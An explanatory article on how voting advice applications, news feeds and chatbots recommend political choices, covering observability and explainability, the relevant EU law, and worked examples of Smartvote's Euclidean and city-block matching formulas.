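# Observable and explainable models in political recommender systems, and the use of large language models

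## Political recommender systems and what it means to observe or explain one

A political recommender system is software that selects or ranks political items, such as parties, candidates, news articles or posts, for a particular user. The three main kinds voters use are voting advice applications, news and social media feeds, and general chatbots that people ask for voting advice. They differ sharply in how much an outsider can find out about why a party or article ranked first, and in whether the user could understand the reason.

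### Voting advice applications

A voting advice application (VAA) presents a voter with policy statements, compares the answers with the positions of parties or candidates on the same statements, and returns a ranked list of matches. It tries to measure congruence, which is how closely a party's positions agree with a voter's, usually weighted by the importance the voter gives each issue. *Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026) cites a September 2025 census that counted more than 80 countries that have had at least one VAA.

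The Dutch StemWijzer, run by the civic education organisation ProDemos, began in 1989 as a booklet. According to ProDemos' *About the StemWijzer*, readers used 60 quotations from election platforms and a scoring table to work out for themselves which party they had most in common with. The first web edition, in 1998, drew 6,500 users. The edition for the 2025 parliamentary election had 30 statements on subjects such as housing, migration and mortgage interest relief, according to ProDemos' *StemWijzer voor de Tweede Kamerverkiezing gelanceerd* (2025). Voters completed this edition more than 8.1 million times, according to ProDemos' *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), compared with a record 9.1 million in 2023.

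The Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung (bpb), Germany's federal agency for civic education, owns the Wahl-O-Mat, which has 38 statements. The bpb counted 26 million uses before the 2025 federal election, up from 21.3 million in 2021. Its *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt erreicht 1 Million Nutzungen* (2026) reported a million uses two days before the state election in Saxony-Anhalt, about double the total of ten years earlier.

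Switzerland's Smartvote, run by the non-profit association Politools, has a harder task because Swiss voters can choose individual candidates as well as party lists. It ranks both using 75 questions. For the 2023 national election, about 85% of candidates filled in the questionnaire, and the site produced 2.1 million advice reports for voters (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025, *Recommender Systems for Democracy*).

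These totals don't show how many people used a VAA, because one voter may fill in the same questionnaire several times or try several VAAs in one campaign. *How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications?* (Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, 2026) therefore uses national election surveys. In the most recent surveys, the share of respondents who said they had used a VAA ranged from 20% in Switzerland to 68% in Finland, both in 2023. Finnish turnout that year was 72.6%, so nearly as many people used a VAA as voted. Germany has no recent survey figure to compare with the 26 million, because the German election study dropped the question after 2013. VAA users are younger, better educated, more interested in politics and somewhat further to the left than the electorate as a whole. A 60-year-old is about 20 percentage points less likely to use a VAA than a 30-year-old.

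It is less certain whether the advice changes votes. A meta-analysis of 22 studies, summarised by Garzia and colleagues, found effects on both turnout and party choice, though their size varied by country and research design. Some later field experiments found an effect on party choice but not on turnout, and at least one found no effect on either. Still, with audiences of this size, even a small effect could change a fair number of votes.

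### Feeds and chatbots

News sites and social networks also recommend political material, mostly without asking users political questions. They infer what to show from behaviour, such as what someone clicked, whom they follow and how long they watched. They also reach more people than VAAs do. Respondents to a survey by the German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) said which online channels they used to learn about the coming federal election; 63% named news websites or apps, 51% social networks and 32% voting aids such as the Wahl-O-Mat.

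The chatbot is the newest of the three. A voter types a question, perhaps adding what matters to them, and gets a recommendation, a comparison or a refusal in prose. General chatbots were not designed as VAAs and have no fixed questionnaire or agreed list of party positions. The distinction is becoming less clear, however, because VAA builders have begun to attach chatbots to their questionnaires. In one of the studies that Garzia and colleagues introduce, van Veggel, Kamoen and Liebrecht interviewed Dutch local politicians about such additions. The politicians saw some potential in AI and insisted that it be accurate, politically neutral and transparent.

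### The common pipeline

All three kinds of system take input from the user, hold data about the items, use a model to relate the two, and rank the results. They may also give a reason for the results.

| Step | Voting advice application | News or social media feed | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Answers to policy statements, often with importance weights | Clicks, follows, viewing time | A typed question and the conversation so far |
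| Item data | Party or candidate positions on the same statements | Articles or posts, and other users' reactions to them | Text absorbed in training, sometimes web pages fetched on the spot |
| Model | A matching rule | Usually a trained model that predicts the user's reaction | A large language model |
| Ranking | By similarity score | By predicted reaction, often with hand-set adjustments | Usually no separate step: the order emerges in the text |
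| Explanation | Comparison statement by statement | A short label, or nothing | Reasons that the model itself writes |

In a VAA the steps are separate, and an outsider can check them one at a time. The item data have a known source. Smartvote's candidates answer the questionnaire themselves, and the bpb states that the positions in the Wahl-O-Mat, and the reasons for them, come solely from the parties. The matching rule turns the user's answers and those of a candidate or party into a similarity score. Smartvote uses a weighted geometric distance for this. The results are then ranked by score.

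In a political recommender system, an explanation can cover either a party's position or the recommendation itself. According to the bpb, the Wahl-O-Mat lets users compare parties directly and read how each party justifies its position. Those justifications explain why a party opposes a speed limit, for example, but a voter who wants to know why that party came third on the list needs the statement-by-statement comparison and the rule for adding up the results.

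A chatbot combines most of the pipeline in a single network, which supplies the party positions, relates them to the user, sets the order in which the parties are named and writes the explanation. If the chatbot searches the web first, part of the item data becomes visible again because readers can open the pages it links to, but they still cannot see how the model used those pages.

### Why a language model counts as a black box

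A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The selection usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Further training makes the model follow instructions and hold a conversation.

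In a trained model, no programmer writes a rule such as "if the user wants a higher retirement age, move this party up". Training spreads any equivalent of that rule across the model's parameters. Such a system is called a black box because anyone can see its inputs and outputs, but nobody can follow how it gets from one to the other.

Political arguments about AI often conflate two obstacles to understanding a model, secrecy and illegibility. A company may keep secret its model's parameters, its training data or the standing instructions it adds to every conversation, and it may change any of them in the middle of a campaign. Disclosure would remove this obstacle, and a legislature could in principle require it. The model would remain illegible, however, even if the law made the developer publish every parameter. Anyone with enough hardware could then run the model and log every multiplication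 that led to an answer, but the log would not provide an intelligible reason for the answer. Researchers can identify what some internal components respond to, but they are far from fully explaining why a model named one party rather than another with similar positions.

A website could also rank candidates by a short formula but keep it secret, so the model would be easy to explain but outsiders could not observe it.

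### Observable and explainable

A model is observable if an outsider can see its inputs, rule and parameters and use them to recompute a recommendation. It is explainable if someone can accurately state, in terms a user understands, why it gave that recommendation and what would have changed it. A model can have one property without the other. For example, a language model with public weights and fixed settings is observable but not explainable. An app whose model is secret is not observable, but it is explainable if it correctly reports, "Party A leads because you agree on 24 of 30 statements; change your answer on housing and Party B leads."

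In that example, the user of the secret app has only the operator's word that the explanation is truthful. An explanation is faithful when it names what actually produced the output, not just a plausible reason, and the simplest way to establish this is to rerun the model with the housing answer changed. Observability therefore matters even to voters who will never rerun the model themselves, provided that someone else can. An audit is a systematic check of this kind by someone who can report independently on the system's code or outputs. Faithfulness is a pressing concern with language models because they write fluent reasons on request, whether or not those reasons had any part in the result.

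Existing VAAs show that a parameter can be observable without being fully explained to users. StemWijzer has a simple weighting rule. ProDemos' *StemWijzer ruim 2,3 miljoen keer ingevuld* (2024) reports that statements users mark as extra important count double. Smartvote lets voters raise or lower the weight of each question to 0, ½, 1 or 2, but Berdoz and colleagues note that the site publishes these values on its "About" page and does not show them beside the questions. An auditor therefore has everything needed to recompute the ranking, while a voter who presses the button for "more important" may not know how much more the question will count.

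### Six properties of a good VAA

Researchers had requirements for VAAs well before language models became a rival. Berdoz and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Garzia and Marschall, list six that any safe VAA should satisfy:

- Reproducibility: the VAA produces recommendations that users can reproduce, and so verify that it is reliable.
- Interpretability: users, including those with little technical expertise, can easily understand the rationale behind the recommendations.
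- Transparency: the matching algorithm and every factor that influences the recommendations are open source.
- Fairness: the VAA goes by issues alone and ignores all other characteristics of voters and candidates.
- Explainability: voters receive clear and intuitive explanations of why the VAA recommends a candidate or list.
- Privacy: the VAA keeps users' responses and preferences private and anonymous.

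Observability, as used here, is close to reproducibility and transparency combined. Explaining a recommender system involves both interpretability and explainability. Interpretability means that the rule is simple enough to understand, while explainability means showing voters how the rule applied to their answers. An operator could choose a simple rule and still never give voters that explanation.

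Fairness has a narrow sense in this list. It forbids the VAA to consider a candidate's age or fame, but it does not guarantee a party any particular visibility, meaning how often the party appears among users' top recommendations. Berdoz and colleagues judge that Smartvote meets most of the six properties. However, it breaks ties between candidates by last name, which violates fairness because a last name is not a political issue. It also let some candidates overwrite their initial answers to a few questions, which damages reproducibility. They warn that a VAA could have all six properties and still be open to manipulation by candidates, its operator or whoever writes the questions.

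### The claim about language models

*Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* (Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues, 2025, PLOS ONE) claims that an LLM should not replace the model in this pipeline, though the paper is mainly about another problem. It aims to shorten political questionnaires by choosing each question based on the user's earlier answers. Such software performs poorly at first because it has little or no user data to learn from, a problem known as a cold start. Other researchers had addressed this by giving an LLM a record of users' past choices and letting it make the recommendations.

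Bachmann and colleagues accept that this works, but object that the LLM then serves "as a black box to *replace* the model within the recommender pipeline". They consider this unviable wherever the model, or part of its logic, "needs to be preserved", above all in politics, where "the underlying model must be observable and explainable".

The objection applies to only one use of language models, and the paper's own method relies on an LLM elsewhere in the pipeline. GPT-4 generated practice answers for a spatial model, a statistical model that places voters, candidates and questions in a space of a few political dimensions. The spatial model still chose the questions.

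The objection also combines a factual premise with a demand. Research can investigate whether people can follow how an LLM reaches a recommendation. The demand that a political recommender be observable and explainable is a norm, which the paper's experiments do not test. Bachmann and colleagues assert it in a few sentences, in a passage that defines neither adjective. In support, they cite a 2021 manifesto on diversity in news recommendation, from the Dagstuhl series in computer science, and a 2022 policy manual on AI and freedom of expression from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Abraham Bernstein and Lucien Heitz co-wrote both the manifesto and the PLOS ONE paper. Judging by their titles, the two cited documents are about news and free expression, so applying the requirement to a VAA, as the paper does, still needs an argument.

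## Arguments for and against requiring open models in politics

### What the two cited documents ask for

The two documents that Bachmann and colleagues cite are both about news and large online platforms, not VAAs. Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2020) wrote the first, *Diversity in News Recommendation*, after a November 2019 workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre that published it in its manifesto series in 2021. Its 22 authors, who come from computer science, law and the social sciences, mainly ask how to keep the news varied when software selects the articles.

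In their manifesto, Bernstein and colleagues call for transparency because news recommenders draw on many sources, some of them unknown to readers, who then can't easily tell from what perspective an article was written. They want users to be told the basis of a recommendation, including the data collected for it, with at least "some reasoning around why users are presented with a particular recommendation". They also want interfaces to show the default settings and give users some idea of how changing a setting would change the output. They ask platforms to open their data and programming interfaces to researchers who audit recommenders, and acknowledge that platforms would have to rethink their policies on trade secrets.

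These demands cover most of what "explainable" means, but less of "observable". Researchers who know which articles each reader was shown can look for patterns, but they can't recompute a recommendation without the rule and its parameters. The manifesto also contains no demand that news organisations avoid models nobody can understand.

The second document, *Spotlight on Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression* (Pirkova, Kettemann and colleagues, 2021), goes further. It is a manual for the member states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), launched by the OSCE's media freedom office in January 2022. It calls on states to "mandate transparency and explainability" of personalised news, including the criteria that give some content priority, so that the public can judge whether a platform is pursuing commercial aims or the public interest. It also recommends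 that the law require platforms to disclose the criteria, parameters and features of the machine-learning models that curate or moderate content. Under its recommendations, users would receive explanations clear enough to contest an automated decision, and independent auditors would have access to source code, data criteria and performance measures, with safeguards for trade secrets.

If states adopted all the manual's demands, auditors could observe a great deal and the public somewhat less. "Parameters" in a policy manual probably means the factors a system takes into account, such as a user's age or an article's popularity, not a neural network's weights. The OSCE told the manual's expert group to focus on content curation at scale by large internet intermediaries. Most of the systems Pirkova and colleagues discuss are recommenders that draw on whatever users post. In a footnote, they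 distinguish these from "closed" recommenders, which choose from a limited list drawn up by the operator. A VAA, with its fixed list of parties or candidates, is closer to the closed kind.

The two documents are not independent endorsements of the claim, since Lucien Heitz helped write both. Each also had many other contributors. The manual carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the OSCE's official position.

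Together, the documents support a duty to give users reasons and to let outsiders check the system. They give little support to the stronger requirement that the model itself be simple enough for people to follow. Both appeared before the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and neither addresses whether a general chatbot could make the recommendations.

### The argument in steps

Since neither document makes the case for VAAs, the argument has to be put together from the wider literature. It could run as follows:

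1. A system that ranks parties, candidates or political posts can influence how people vote or which political matters they notice.
2. Parties and voters should therefore be able to contest a ranking that they believe is wrong.
3. An operator that promises to treat parties equally should be able to prove that it does.
4. Voters should make up their own minds, so a recommendation should come with reasons that they can weigh and reject.
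5. People can contest a ranking, or prove that it is fair, only if they can recompute it. Voters can weigh the reasons only if the reasons are true and they can understand them.
6. A political recommender must therefore be observable and explainable.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and the evidence on VAAs is mixed. Gemenis (2024) suggests some reasons for this in *Artificial intelligence and voting advice applications*. Early studies often relied on what users said about themselves, and overlooked that VAA users are already more interested in politics. Later studies tried to correct for this, and linked VAA use to higher turnout in Switzerland, the Netherlands and Finland, but not in Greece. Some randomised experiments found an effect only among undecided or centrist voters, and researchers are less likely to publish null results. However, Premise 1 requires only that influence is possible.

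With feeds, the issue is attention more than votes. Pirkova and colleagues point out that during the COVID-19 pandemic several platforms changed their recommenders to favour trusted health authorities. How well this worked is disputed, but it showed that an operator can quickly change what a very large audience sees.

A German court case illustrates the right to contest a ranking. According to Gemenis, a minor party complained in 2019 that the Wahl-O-Mat let users compare only eight parties at a time, which could disadvantage smaller and less familiar parties. A court in Cologne forced the site offline during the European Parliament campaign. The party won without seeing any source code because every user could see the limit of eight. It could name the exact rule it objected to, and the operator could change that rule. A party that a chatbot seldom recommends could count how often this happens,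 but it would have no comparable rule to challenge in court.

A Finnish voting advice application (VAA) shows why equal treatment of candidates needs proof. For the 2015 parliamentary election, Pajala and colleagues worked with the newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* on a VAA that adjusted its matches using candidates' social media activity, their mentions in newspapers and their political power, measured by whether they already held office. Gemenis criticises the measure of political power because it favoured the existing political elite over challengers. He could trace this bias to its source because the designers had described their weights in print. If a language model had learned the same bias from its training text, a critic might have measured it, but could not have identified a term in a formula for the designers to delete.

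Premise 4, on the voter's own judgement, is the most contested on principle. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) argue that the main benefit of a language model is that voters would not have to learn where the parties stand. They could state their preferences and priorities and be told the best match. On this view the goal is congruence, and an opaque system that reliably achieves it is sufficient. The political theorists Fossen and Anderson, whose work Gemenis summarises, object that even ordinary VAAs are based on too narrow a view of what voters lack, since some voters have no settled opinion on an issue and need arguments more than a match. People who accept this objection will want a recommender to give reasons even when its matches are accurate, while those who care only about congruence may not. More data on accuracy will not settle this disagreement.

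### Opaque matching and the case for interpretable models

Gemenis is the main source for the criticism that VAAs are opaque. He criticizes systems older than chatbots, including "social" VAAs, which recommend a party based on how like-minded users intend to vote, not on the parties' own positions. One version sorts users into groups with similar answers. Another trains a classifier, a program that learns from the first users' answers and voting intentions to predict the choices of later users.

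He also discusses a "learning VAA" by Romero Moreno and colleagues. They selected users who said they vote on the issues and fitted the matching rule to those users' voting intentions. The data therefore determine how much a "neutral" answer differs from "agree" and how heavily each question counts, which the designers decide in an ordinary VAA.

Gemenis objects to such methods because researchers can't see when an opaque model relies on accidental patterns in its training data, and because operators can't explain the results to users, who may lose trust in VAAs altogether. He adds that predicting how people intend to vote is a poor test of advice, because it assumes that everyone votes on the issues. He accepts some light uses of machine learning, such as showing users how their answers compare with those of each party's average supporter, but concludes that for matching in general it lacks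 the transparency that voter information tools require. He also refers to the Lausanne Declaration, which called for more transparency in the design of VAAs.

Gemenis's criticism of the learning VAA is about explanation more than observation. Even if its designers published every learned weight, users would have to work through a complex calculation to understand why one party came first. Gemenis acknowledges that conventional VAAs have a milder form of this problem, since their operators often fail to explain how they draw political maps or treat missing answers. But those operators could explain their rules if they wanted to.

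The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the more general case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). A common response to an opaque model is to build a second, simpler model that explains its results. Rudin argues that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful. If the simple model always agreed with the complex one, the complex one would be unnecessary. Where they disagree, the explanation is wrong, and the user may not know which cases those are. She recommends using a model that people can follow instead of trying to explain an opaque one afterwards.

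The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate. Rudin replies that they often lose little or no accuracy on structured data with meaningful variables. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A list of three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

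A VAA questionnaire produces the kind of data Rudin has in mind, a few dozen answers on fixed scales, each with a clear meaning. Workable matching rules for such data already exist, so anyone who wants to replace them with a language model should have to show what the voter gains. The argument is weaker for an open conversation, in which a voter describes a family's problems or asks about an issue missing from the questionnaire, because a fixed formula cannot read free text. Voting advice also differs from Rudin's main examples, such as court decisions about defendants, because the voter is free to ignore it.

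### Four objections

#### Newspapers and friends are opaque too

Newspapers endorse parties and friends give political advice without publishing how they reached their views. The OECD's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (2025) likens a social media recommender to a newspaper editor who works for each user personally. If society lets human editors keep their reasons private, it may seem arbitrary to require explanations from a program.

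A feed, however, is different for every user, as Pirkova and colleagues emphasise, and no outsider sees the whole, whereas all readers of a printed newspaper see the same front page, which its rivals can examine and attack. A friend may be just as biased, but influences only a few people, who usually know something about the friend's politics. Public VAAs such as the Wahl-O-Mat also promise to be neutral, unlike a newspaper that endorses a party.

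The objection succeeds against a blanket rule. A small recommender that openly favours one side is much like a party newspaper, and its readers can discount its advice accordingly. Bernstein and colleagues oppose applying broadcasting rules to news recommenders and would rather let users choose among several. This choice partly makes up for a lack of openness, because users who distrust one recommender can compare it with another. It helps less when a few companies supply the models behind most of the alternatives.

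#### Testing the outputs may be enough

Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. By the same logic, a language model that gave good advice in thousands of test cases would not need to be understood. Atkinson and Saproza partly adopt this view. They acknowledge that the process is opaque but suggest that comparing the results with a benchmark could still give people reason to trust them. Their test used the policy preferences of 6,022 people who voted in Germany's 2025 federal election.

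Voting advice has no outcome that almost everyone accepts as a measure of success, as survival is in drug trials. Gemenis notes that different matching rules are very likely to give the same user different results, so a tester must first decide which rule defines a good match. Atkinson and Saproza chose a formula that adds up the distances between voter and party on three issues, weighted by how important each issue is to the voter, and readers can dispute that choice because the formula is in the paper. A black box can therefore be tested only against an open model.

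It is also hard to find the cause of a bias through testing. Atkinson and Saproza found that the language model favoured some parties over others compared with their formula, and they described such biases as extremely difficult to trace. A disadvantaged party would have evidence of unequal treatment, but nobody could identify which part of the model to correct. And a test result applies only to the version tested, which the developer may replace before election day.

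Open models still need output tests, because even a published rule can favour certain parties in ways that nobody notices until someone runs it on real answers. A public VAA should be able to pass both an openness check and an output test.

#### Few users read explanations

Most people never open a website's terms of service, so they are unlikely to study a matching formula. Researchers who favour transparency partly concede this. Bernstein and colleagues report that transparency combined with user control can make a recommender more trustworthy, but that the results for transparency alone are weaker. They add that nobody yet understands well which kinds of transparency help which users. Even simple displays can mislead, as research by Bruinsma, which Gemenis cites, suggests that different users interpret the same VAA result in very different ways.

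This is an argument against long technical disclosures as a service to voters, but a much weaker one against observability, which can work through a small number of specialists. CNTI's *Enhancing Algorithmic Transparency* distinguishes policies that aim to empower users from those that aim to empower regulators. Policies of the second kind could also empower parties, journalists and academics. If one of them finds an error and the operator corrects it, every voter benefits, including those who didn't know the formula was public. Operators sometimes object that these specialists may also exploit what they learn, a risk that depends on the particular rule.

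The objection is more damaging to premise 4, because a voter who skips the explanation has not used it to form a judgement, however accurate it was. The defence has to be that people are entitled to an explanation even if they seldom ask for one, much as a defendant is entitled to a written judgment. A short comparison of answers next to the result would also take voters far less effort to read than a description of the algorithm. Studies with voters are needed to establish what users want from a political recommender.

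#### A language model may reach voters whom VAAs miss

The fourth objection is that openness has a drawback, whereas the previous three were that it is unnecessary or useless. Gemenis warns that VAAs may widen existing inequalities in participation, because the typical user is well educated and interested in politics. He doubts that social media advertising can solve the problem, because the platforms' algorithms favour people likely to click, who tend to be older male graduates.

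Atkinson and Saproza argue that language models could do better than VAAs. Millions of people already have them in everyday apps and consult them about health or money. Typing a question is also easier than filling in a rigid questionnaire, and voters can start with the issues that matter to them instead of the ones a VAA's designers chose. In their simulation, the model's advice improved congruence most among voters with little formal education or interest in politics. If these voters would otherwise get no advice, requiring an open model could leave them worse off.

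The argument is serious, but part of it is still conjecture. Atkinson and Saproza infer from the general popularity of chatbots that voters less interested in politics would ask them for political advice. Their simulation took each person's preferences from a survey, so it could not show who would start such a conversation or how clearly they would describe their views. Voters with little political knowledge are also the least likely to notice when a chatbot misstates a party's position. Reaching more of these voters is valuable if the advice is good, but it would also expose more of them to bad advice.

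A political recommender system may be able to have both reach and openness. A chatbot could talk with users while a published rule matched them to parties, which would keep the interface easy to use and still let outsiders check the ranking. The objection about reach therefore supports using language models somewhere in the system more clearly than it supports using them to rank the parties.

### What European law requires

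Two European Union laws come close to this requirement. The Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates online intermediaries and imposes more duties on the largest. *Regulating high-reach AI* (Söderlund, Engström and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "high-reach" for the AI systems whose transparency the Act regulates. The AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems mainly by their purpose and the risk they pose.

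Article 27 of the Digital Services Act covers online platforms, which store information at their users' request and distribute it to the public. Their terms must set out in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems: the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The terms must also describe any options for changing these parameters. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them easily where the ranked content appears. Small companies are generally exempt.

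Four further articles apply only to very large platforms and search engines. These are services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has formally designated:

- Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. The risks include negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and the assessment must take account of how the recommender works.
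- Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, for example by testing and adapting their algorithms.
- Article 38 requires at least one option for each recommender that does not depend on profiling the user.
- Article 40 gives regulators access to data and lets them demand an explanation of an algorithm's design, logic, functioning and testing. Approved researchers can also obtain data to study systemic risks.

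These duties fall well short of requiring a fully observable model. A platform can satisfy Article 27 with a general description that would not let anyone recompute a feed. Article 40 gives deeper access, but only to regulators and approved researchers, not to the public or to a party with a complaint.

Point 8(b) of Annex III to the AI Act lists as high-risk any AI system intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or people's voting behaviour. It exempts tools whose output voters do not encounter directly, such as software that organises a campaign's logistics. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and make the system transparent enough for the organisations that deploy it to interpret its output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since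 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Article 86 of the Act also provides a right to an explanation, but it is unlikely to help a voter. It covers decisions an organisation makes about a person based on a high-risk system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects, whereas with voting advice the voter makes the decision.

How these provisions apply to VAAs and chatbots depends on definitions written mostly with other services in mind:

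| Provision | Conventional VAA | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Doubtful | Doubtful, unless it forms part of an online platform's recommender |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34, 35, 38 and 40 | No, because its audience is too small | Only if it is designated, or forms part of a designated service |
| AI Act, Annex III, point 8(b) | Probably not, if people wrote the matching rule | Disputed; depends on its intended purpose |

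A VAA resembles a platform in that it publishes information that parties or candidates supply, but its operator sets the questions and produces the comparison. A free service from a public agency may also not be the kind of economic service the Digital Services Act covers. The Act's duties for very large services do not apply in any case, because even the Wahl-O-Mat's 26 million uses over a whole campaign fall below the monthly threshold. Smartvote serves voters in Switzerland, which is not in the EU.

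Chatbots are difficult to classify under the Act because they write their own answers instead of distributing posts that users have asked them to store. This suggests that a chatbot alone is not an online platform. A chatbot that searches the web looks more like a search engine, which the Act defines as a service that lets users query, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. The definition leaves unclear how to classify a chatbot that answers one question from a web search and the next from its training. The position is clearer when a company builds a chatbot into a platform or search engine that the Commission has already designated, because the company must include the chatbot in its assessment of that service's risks.

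Under the AI Act, a conventional VAA may not count as AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, and a recital excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people. StemWijzer's counting of agreements appears to fit that exclusion. A VAA that learns, or that uses a language model to choose the party, would not fit it. Its classification would then depend on whether advice counts as "influencing" voting behaviour. An operator could argue that the VAA only informs voters, and could cite a recital that gives the danger of undue interference with the right to vote as the reason for the category. A critic could answer that the plain words of the annex cover any system built to tell people which party suits them.

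Whether a general chatbot is high-risk depends on the use its provider intends, as shown in the instructions, marketing and technical documentation. OpenAI announced before the 2024 US presidential election that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates. A provider could cite such a policy as evidence that voting advice is not an intended use. Yet most of the language models that Atkinson and Saproza tested named a party when pressed. A chatbot could therefore advise many voters and remain outside the high-risk category. If a newspaper used the same model to build a dedicated voting adviser, and the adviser fell within point 8(b), Article 25 would give the newspaper the duties of a high-risk provider.

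## Analysis of open matching rules: how they work and what inspection finds

Several VAA operators publish their matching rules in enough detail for outsiders to follow the calculation. According to the bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022), the Wahl-O-Mat counts a statement double if the user gives it extra weight and leaves it out if the user skips it. The Swiss VAA Smartvote has published more, and its operator, Politools, has also given researchers access to users' anonymised answers. Some of the most detailed evidence on how an open rule works in practice therefore comes from Switzerland.

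### Two ways to measure distance

Smartvote turns every answer into a number from 0 to 100. On its policy questions, "yes" is 100, "rather yes" 75, "rather no" 25 and "no" 0, and there is no neutral option. Statements about values have seven answer options and budget questions have five. Candidates have to answer every question, but voters may skip questions, and Smartvote leaves the skipped ones out of the calculation.

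Until 2025, Smartvote compared voters and candidates using a weighted Euclidean distance. This is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, extended to one dimension per question. Smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2019), or method description, gives the formula:

distance = √ Σ (wᵢ × (vᵢ − cᵢ))²

Here vᵢ is the voter's answer to question i, cᵢ is the candidate's answer and wᵢ is the weight the voter gives the question: ½, 1 or 2. The symbol Σ means adding up the results for all the questions the voter answered. Smartvote then turned the distance into a percentage by comparing it with the largest distance possible under the same weights:

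score = 100 × (1 − distance ÷ maximum distance), with maximum distance = √ Σ (100 × wᵢ)²

According to Smartvote's *Voting recommendation*, the site now uses a city-block distance, which adds up the differences without squaring them:

distance = Σ wᵢ × |vᵢ − cᵢ|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. City-block distance gets its name from walking through a city, where people can't cut across the blocks. Researchers often write L1 for this distance and L2 for the Euclidean one.

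Consider a voter who answers four policy questions and leaves every weight at 1:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Euclidean distance (score) | City-block distance (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Candidate A | 75 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 50 (75%) | 100 (75%) |
| Candidate B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 75 (62.5%) | 75 (81.25%) |

Candidate A differs from the voter by 25 on each of the four questions, so A's Euclidean distance is √(4 × 25²) = 50. Candidate B matches the voter exactly on three questions and differs by 75 on the fourth, which gives a distance of 75 under both the Euclidean and city-block rules. The Euclidean rule therefore ranks A first. The city-block rule adds up the differences, which gives A a distance of 100 and ranks B first.

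The two rules give different results because the Euclidean rule squares each difference. A difference of 75 counts nine times as much as a difference of 25 in the Euclidean sum, but only three times as much in the city-block sum. The Euclidean rule suits voters who think one sharp disagreement is worse than several mild ones, while the city-block rule suits those who would add up their disagreements.

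The percentages are easy to misread. Under the Euclidean rule, A scores 75% with no answers identical to the voter's, while B scores 62.5% with three identical answers out of four. Smartvote's *Frequently asked questions* warns users that a 70% match does not mean 70% identical answers, and this remains true under the new rule.

### Recomputing a match and testing an explanation

Recomputing a match means applying the published formula to the voter's and the candidate's answers and comparing the result with the site's score. In 2019, Smartvote told users that they could do this by hand or in a program such as Excel. If the site showed 70% for candidate A but the formula gave 75%, the voter would know that something other than the published rule had affected the score, such as a software bug, an altered answer or a secret adjustment.

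Berdoz and colleagues tried to recompute the recommendations Smartvote gave before the 2023 election. They couldn't reproduce some of them, and traced the failures to changes in the data. Some candidates had deleted their profiles after publication, and Smartvote had let 17 others correct clear errors. Recomputing a match therefore requires both the formula and a record of the answers when the match was made.

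A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result. Suppose the voter in the example marks question 4 as unimportant, which halves its weight. Under the Euclidean rule, B's distance falls from 75 to 37.5, while A's falls only from 50 to about 45.1. B now leads by about 79% to 75%. A faithful explanation of the original result would be "A is first because question 4 has its normal weight. If it were marked as unimportant, B would be first." Anyone can check this by running the formula twice. The formula also shows that the two candidates tie at a weight of about 0.61, below which B leads.

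The position of the weight in the formula can change the ranking. Smartvote multiplied each difference by its weight before squaring, so a question marked as important counted four times as much in the sum, even though its published weight was 2. If it had applied the weights after squaring, halving question 4 would have left A ahead, at 46.8 against 53.0. Both versions are weighted Euclidean distances, so outsiders who knew only the method's name could not tell which candidate should come first.

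The new rule avoids this problem because a weight of 2 doubles a question's contribution. However, Smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2026) for the recommendation explains the city-block rule with four questions at normal weight and gives no general formula with weights, so readers have to infer that the weights are also included in the maximum distance. Whether they are included affects the percentages but not the ranking, because a voter's maximum distance is the same for every candidate.

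### The spatial model

A distance formula can use only the answers a voter has given. A spatial model can also estimate the missing ones, by placing the voter on a political map and looking at how people in that position tend to answer. Bachmann and colleagues need these estimates for their adaptive questionnaire, which selects the question whose answer the model is least sure of. Their model works as follows:

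1. **Draw the map.** Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, looks for the weighted combination of answers that varies most from person to person, then for a second combination that captures most of the remaining variation. Each person's values on the two combinations become coordinates, x and y. In the Swiss data, the first dimension roughly separates left from right, and the second separates liberals from conservatives.
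2. **Fit one logistic regression per question.** A logistic regression estimates the probability of a "yes" at every point on the map: probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bx + cy)). The numbers a, b and c are fitted separately for each question. The method needs yes-or-no data, so the software converts each graded answer at random, in proportion to its strength. A "rather yes" on a four-step question becomes a "yes" about two times in three.
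3. **Place the voter.** The model starts with a range of plausible positions. Each answer makes some positions more likely and others less so.
4. **Predict the missing answers.** The model reads off the probability of a "yes" to each unanswered question at the voter's estimated position.
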